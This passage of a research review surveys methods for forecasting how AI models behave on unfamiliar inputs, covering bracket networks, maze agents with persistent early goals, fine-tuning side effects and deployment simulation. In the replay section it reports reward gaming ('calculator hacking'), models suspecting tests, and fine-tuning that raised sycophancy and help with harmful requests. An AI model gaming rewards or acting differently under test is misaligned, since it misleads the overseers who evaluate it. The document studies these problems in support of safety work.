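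Networks with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. This held for both two-layer and three-layer networks, and among networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every such group where behaviour varied widely, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, which fits their failure to learn the nesting rule.

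This does use familiar inputs to forecast behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but it predicts only tendencies. Having many similar networks also made it possible to check the interpretation of the pattern. The developer of a large language model usually has only one finished model, and no simple measure like depth to compare its attention with.

### Why the pattern need not be the cause

Li and colleagues used an ablation that made every head attend equally to all earlier positions to test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule.

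Networks with negative-depth detectors then did worse on the test strings, but networks with sign-matching heads generally did better. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less consistently. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

The string `())(` suggests how this could happen. It ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head attends mainly to the first, second and fourth brackets, and less to the third, which is the only one that shows the string is not properly nested. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They don't seem to be leftovers from early training, because they were more common in networks with weight decay.

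Some heads also changed roles on the test strings. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 23 percent no longer were, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth detectors. A correct description of what such a head did on familiar inputs would therefore have been wrong for unfamiliar ones.

The ablation's effects on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effects on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of only 0.24. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.5 percent, so ordinary tests showed little of the damage, as with BERT's core heads. Perhaps a network has several ways of solving familiar problems, only some of which work on new ones.

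Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found causes more useful for prediction. They predicted whether language models would answer correctly in tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the intermediate results on which its answers normally depend, and the other uses the values of those results. On unfamiliar inputs, both predicted better than methods that ignore what causes the model's answers.

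The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Huang and colleagues judged individual answers, so it mattered whether the mechanism behind each answer had worked. The aim of the bracket experiment was to tell which rule a network had learned, and a by-product of learning a rule can reveal that even if the rule doesn't depend on the by-product.

### Learning to read a model's reasoning

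Some models reason in writing, and this text is another kind of evidence about how they will behave, though it often leaves out things that influenced the model. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a second network to predict behaviour from the text without assuming that it accurately explains the model's answer.

The forecaster reads one prompt, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts either how likely the model is to give the same answer again or how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. To get training data for the second task, Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times on the full prompt and ten times with each part removed. If an answer appears in nine of the ten runs with the full prompt but only three of the ten without a certain sentence, it depends heavily on that sentence.

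The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning. The forecasters did best when they started as copies of the model they were predicting, which suggests that the reasoning contains some information that model can use better than other readers can.

Predicting how an answer depends on parts of the prompt is close to predicting which cues matter. But a sentence may affect the answer by changing the heuristic or just by supplying a fact the model needed, and its effect alone doesn't show which. The forecasts are also limited to inputs similar to those the model has already seen, either the same prompt or that prompt with a part removed. Forecasters trained on two sets of problems needed some further training to work on a third. The main experiments used a model with 7 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method works for leading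 models.

### Maze agents with one or two goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to forecast behaviour from training history. They trained agents (programs that choose actions) to find an object in small mazes. The object was black, red or blue, and its shape was a cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent received a reward for reaching the object and a small penalty for every other step.

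Twelve agents learned to find one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, adding 96 agents. Further agents had an irrelevant object in the maze for at least part of their training, bringing the total to 298.

Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They added another colour and two new shapes, making 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and tested each agent on every pair 100 times. Training had rewarded an agent for reaching one particular object at a time, so it didn't determine what the agent should do when neither object was its goal, or when a maze contained both of its goals.

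The agents could have behaved erratically, but most of their choices fit a simple model in which each object has a score:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that the agent will choose A over B 73 percent of the time. If B's score is also one point higher than C's, it predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88 percent of the time. The model can therefore predict a choice between two objects from how the agent chose between each of them and other objects. Brown and Young estimated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Leaving out pairs that were close to a tie, the object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of cases.

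### Early goals that persist

The scores showed that agents had learned to value colours and shapes, not just the exact object they had trained on. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly preferred red objects. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents often kept their early goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. An observer who knew only about the latest training would have missed these preferences. The agent went to the red cross in its training mazes, so its earlier goals could show only when other objects appeared.

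Agents came to value a feature more if both goals shared it, and this limited how much they valued the new feature. When an agent switched from red diamonds to red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

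### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights in each agent's network. The simulation works as follows:

1. Each of the four colours and six shapes has a value. An object's value, *v*, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
2. When training begins, a simulated agent reaches the goal with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*v*).
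3. The simulation repeatedly adjusts the ten numbers to increase *p* + τ · h(*p*). Here h(*p*) is a measure of uncertainty that is largest when *p* is one half, and τ determines how much weight it has. This term stops the agent from becoming completely reliable.
4. When the goal's value reaches 1/τ, there is nothing left to gain, so learning stops.
5. If there is a second training stage, it starts with the values from the first.
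6. The final values then predict what the agent will do in a maze with two objects. The probability of choosing object A is e^*v*_A / (e^*v*_A + e^*v*_B + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

If **φ** lists the features of the goal and **w** is the list of ten numbers, the change in each step is proportional to

(1 − τ*v*) · *p*(1 − *p*) · S^T**φ**, with *v* = **φ** · S**w**

The table S represents how quickly the agents learn about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. Its 55 adjustable entries, together with τ and a starting value, make 57 settings, which are the same for all 298 agents.

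As a simplified example, suppose agents learn equally fast about every feature, all values start at zero, and τ is 0.5. Learning then stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

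In the third row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Its value has to rise by only one more point, which is split between red and cross. Cross therefore gains half of what it would have gained without the earlier training, while diamond keeps its value. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent goal was a cross.

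In the real data, the estimated learning speed was 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. A red cross should therefore lead an agent to value mainly crosses, and a red diamond should lead it to value red a little more than diamonds, much as Brown and Young observed.

The method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which describes how animals learn to associate signals with events. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because it already expects the food. Similarly, an agent that already values red learns less about crosses.

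### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on new training histories, Brown and Young fitted the 57 settings to three quarters of the training sequences and predicted the choices of agents trained on the rest. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities exactly match the agent's choices.

| Prediction | Error on held-out training sequences |
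|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |

For comparison, scores estimated from each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092 on those same choices. The method therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap in error between guessing and using these scores, without using any choices by the agents it was predicting. Knowing the order of the two stages improved the predictions only slightly, much less than knowing about both stages did.

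The method also worked for more complicated training than it was fitted to. With settings fitted only to agents with one goal, the error for agents with two goals was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. Brown and Young don't give a percentage of correct predictions for held-out sequences, but on the data used for fitting, the method identified the agent's preferred object in 79 to 88 percent of clear cases, depending on how the calculation treated runs in which the agent reached neither object.

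All the agents had the same design and trained in the same kind of maze. The study also trained only one agent on each training sequence, so it doesn't show how much two agents with the same history would differ. In the bracket experiment, such differences were sometimes very large.

### Whether one set of scores rules out switching

If one set of scores predicts nearly 90 percent of an agent's choices, that is evidence against some kinds of switching between goals. For example, an agent that compared shapes in some pairs and colours in others could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores could describe all three preferences.

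But the tests changed the objects while the mazes always looked much the same, and nothing in the background indicated whether the agent was in the situation of its first training stage or its second. If all the tests took place in the same context, an agent with a separate set of scores for each context would behave exactly like an agent with only one set.

Researchers could test for switching by giving the mazes in each training stage a different floor colour, then showing the agent every pair of objects on both colours. If the same scores predicted its choices on both, that would be good evidence against switching based on floor colour. If the agent preferred diamonds on one colour and crosses on the other, a forecaster would need two sets of scores and a rule for when each applies.

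Consistent scores don't show how the agent makes its choice either. An agent could add the values of colour and shape, as in the model, or it could compare the shapes first and look at the colours only if the shapes were the same, a kind of take-the-best. Either method would produce a consistent ranking of all 24 objects. The error was 0.125 when each score had to be the sum of a colour value and a shape value, and fell to 0.092 when each object could have its own score, so simple addition doesn't fully account for the choices.

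### From mazes to language models

The same researchers want to extend this approach to language models, in a programme they call developmental cognitive interpretability. The idea is to describe a model in terms of things like goals and preferences, and to predict how these develop from one stage of training to the next. It rests on four assumptions:

1. A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has some structure.
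2. A small number of interpretable quantities can capture this structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict how these quantities change.
4. Researchers can learn from similar models how training affects the quantities and how the quantities affect behaviour, and what they learn will apply to new kinds of training and new situations.

The maze results support all four assumptions in one simple setting. For language models, the researchers cite evidence that the first assumption holds in many areas and that scores can describe many of the models' stated values, but they acknowledge that the models' behaviour can also be highly conditional. Nobody had directly tested the third and fourth assumptions on language models when the researchers set out the programme.

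Conditional behaviour could be a serious problem, because a single score for answering can't describe the models that answered a question with one tag and refused it with another. A theory could include the tag as another feature, but only if someone knew it mattered. In the mazes, the researchers knew every feature that varied because they had chosen the colours and shapes themselves.

### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

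Several studies from 2026 bear on the last two assumptions, because they try to predict how fine-tuning in one area will change a language model's behaviour in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, for example, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on subjects such as cooking and DIY. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

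Φ⁻¹(rate in the other area) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training area)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. For example, if α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 16 percent of the time. If the medical rate were 84 percent, the DIY rate would be 31 percent.

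For each pair of areas, roughly the same line fit all five models, regardless of learning rate or length of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent of the variation in sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). One exception was training on sports and testing on medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

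Fine-tuning only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice, so models could learn the behaviour in one area with less effect on others. The slope for sycophancy hardly changed. A forecaster may therefore need to know which parts of a model the training changed, as well as what data it used. The forecaster also needs results from other models in the same two areas, so cannot fit a line for an area that nobody has tested.

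In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour. They trained three models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or risk-taking, measured how 23 other traits changed, and compared ways of predicting those changes. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the changes after fine-tuning on examples.

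| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning of the trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

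Much of the change had little to do with the trait the researchers were training. One of the models tended to drift back towards how it behaved before it was trained as an assistant, whichever trait it was learning. This fits the suggestion that models fall back on earlier training in situations that later training didn't cover.

Some side effects would have been hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples also had different side effects, even when they targeted the same trait. Hunter and colleagues point out that the persona view doesn't explain this difference. They ran each experiment only once, so chance may account for some of it.

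Developers would like a forecast before they train a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The test of the forecasting method used held-out datasets and the five most capable models.

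Leading language models did badly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 percent, about the same as guessing. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues did better by estimating four quantities: how often this kind of misbehaviour had emerged in other training runs, how consistently the data encouraged it, how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour in general, and how often the model already misbehaved in this way. A language model judged the data, and a simple statistical formula combined the four numbers. This raised accuracy to 69.7 percent. But the method predicted how often a model picked a bad answer to multiple-choice questions, which is only a rough guide to how it would behave in conversation.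 When they used the method to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models often did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little clear benefit in open-ended tests.

The direction of a fine-tuning side effect may be easier to predict than its size. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) estimates unintended behaviour without fine-tuning the model. In one case, it predicted a rate of 23.2 percent, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4 percent. Methods based on keywords or the meaning of the training text predicted no change.

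### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to make the test inputs more like those a model will receive in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast of how common it would be after release.

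The main test forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Across these forecasts and similar ones for earlier releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84 percent of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4 alone, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed.

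The largest error concerned calculator hacking, a way of gaming the reward that first appeared in an earlier model. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

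Models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use, which removes one cue that could make test behaviour misleading. The method works by giving test designers examples of many inputs that would otherwise be unfamiliar to them. But it can't sample a situation that no user has yet created, and it will usually miss an extremely rare one. The forecasts also covered only ordinary ChatGPT conversations, excluding business customers and conversations with attached files.

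### What people expect from a few answers

Most users have no access to a model's internals or training history, so they try a few questions and decide what else the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make this judgement. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

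For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A small language model trained on people's judgements could often predict which pairs would change their estimate. Its average predicted chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. People seem to assume that a model that fails an easy question will also fail a hard one, but that success on the easy question is little evidence of how it will do on the hard one.

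These assumptions work better for people than for models. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were good at predicting whether a person who had answered one question correctly would also answer a related one correctly, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 70B kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identically worded question that a person who could answer the first would almost certainly get right.

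A model that can do more may be less useful to someone who misjudges its abilities. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If users recognise that the first is limited to arithmetic but conclude that the second can do all mathematics, they will get more wrong answers from the second.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They estimated people's expectations with their small language model and scored how well these expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 had the best score when right and wrong answers counted equally (0.569). It had the worst when mistakes were penalised heavily (0.379), but this was only slightly below the best score of 0.392. These models are several generations old, and people's expectations may have improved because they have much more experience with language models than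 in 2024. However, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reported that people still predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a more systematic way to generalise from a model's answers. The method rates what each question requires and builds a profile of each model's abilities from its results. In tests of 15 language models on 63 tasks, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than several statistical methods, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks. Such a profile predicts whether an answer will be right, but two bracket networks with the same profile on familiar strings could still give opposite answers to `())(`.
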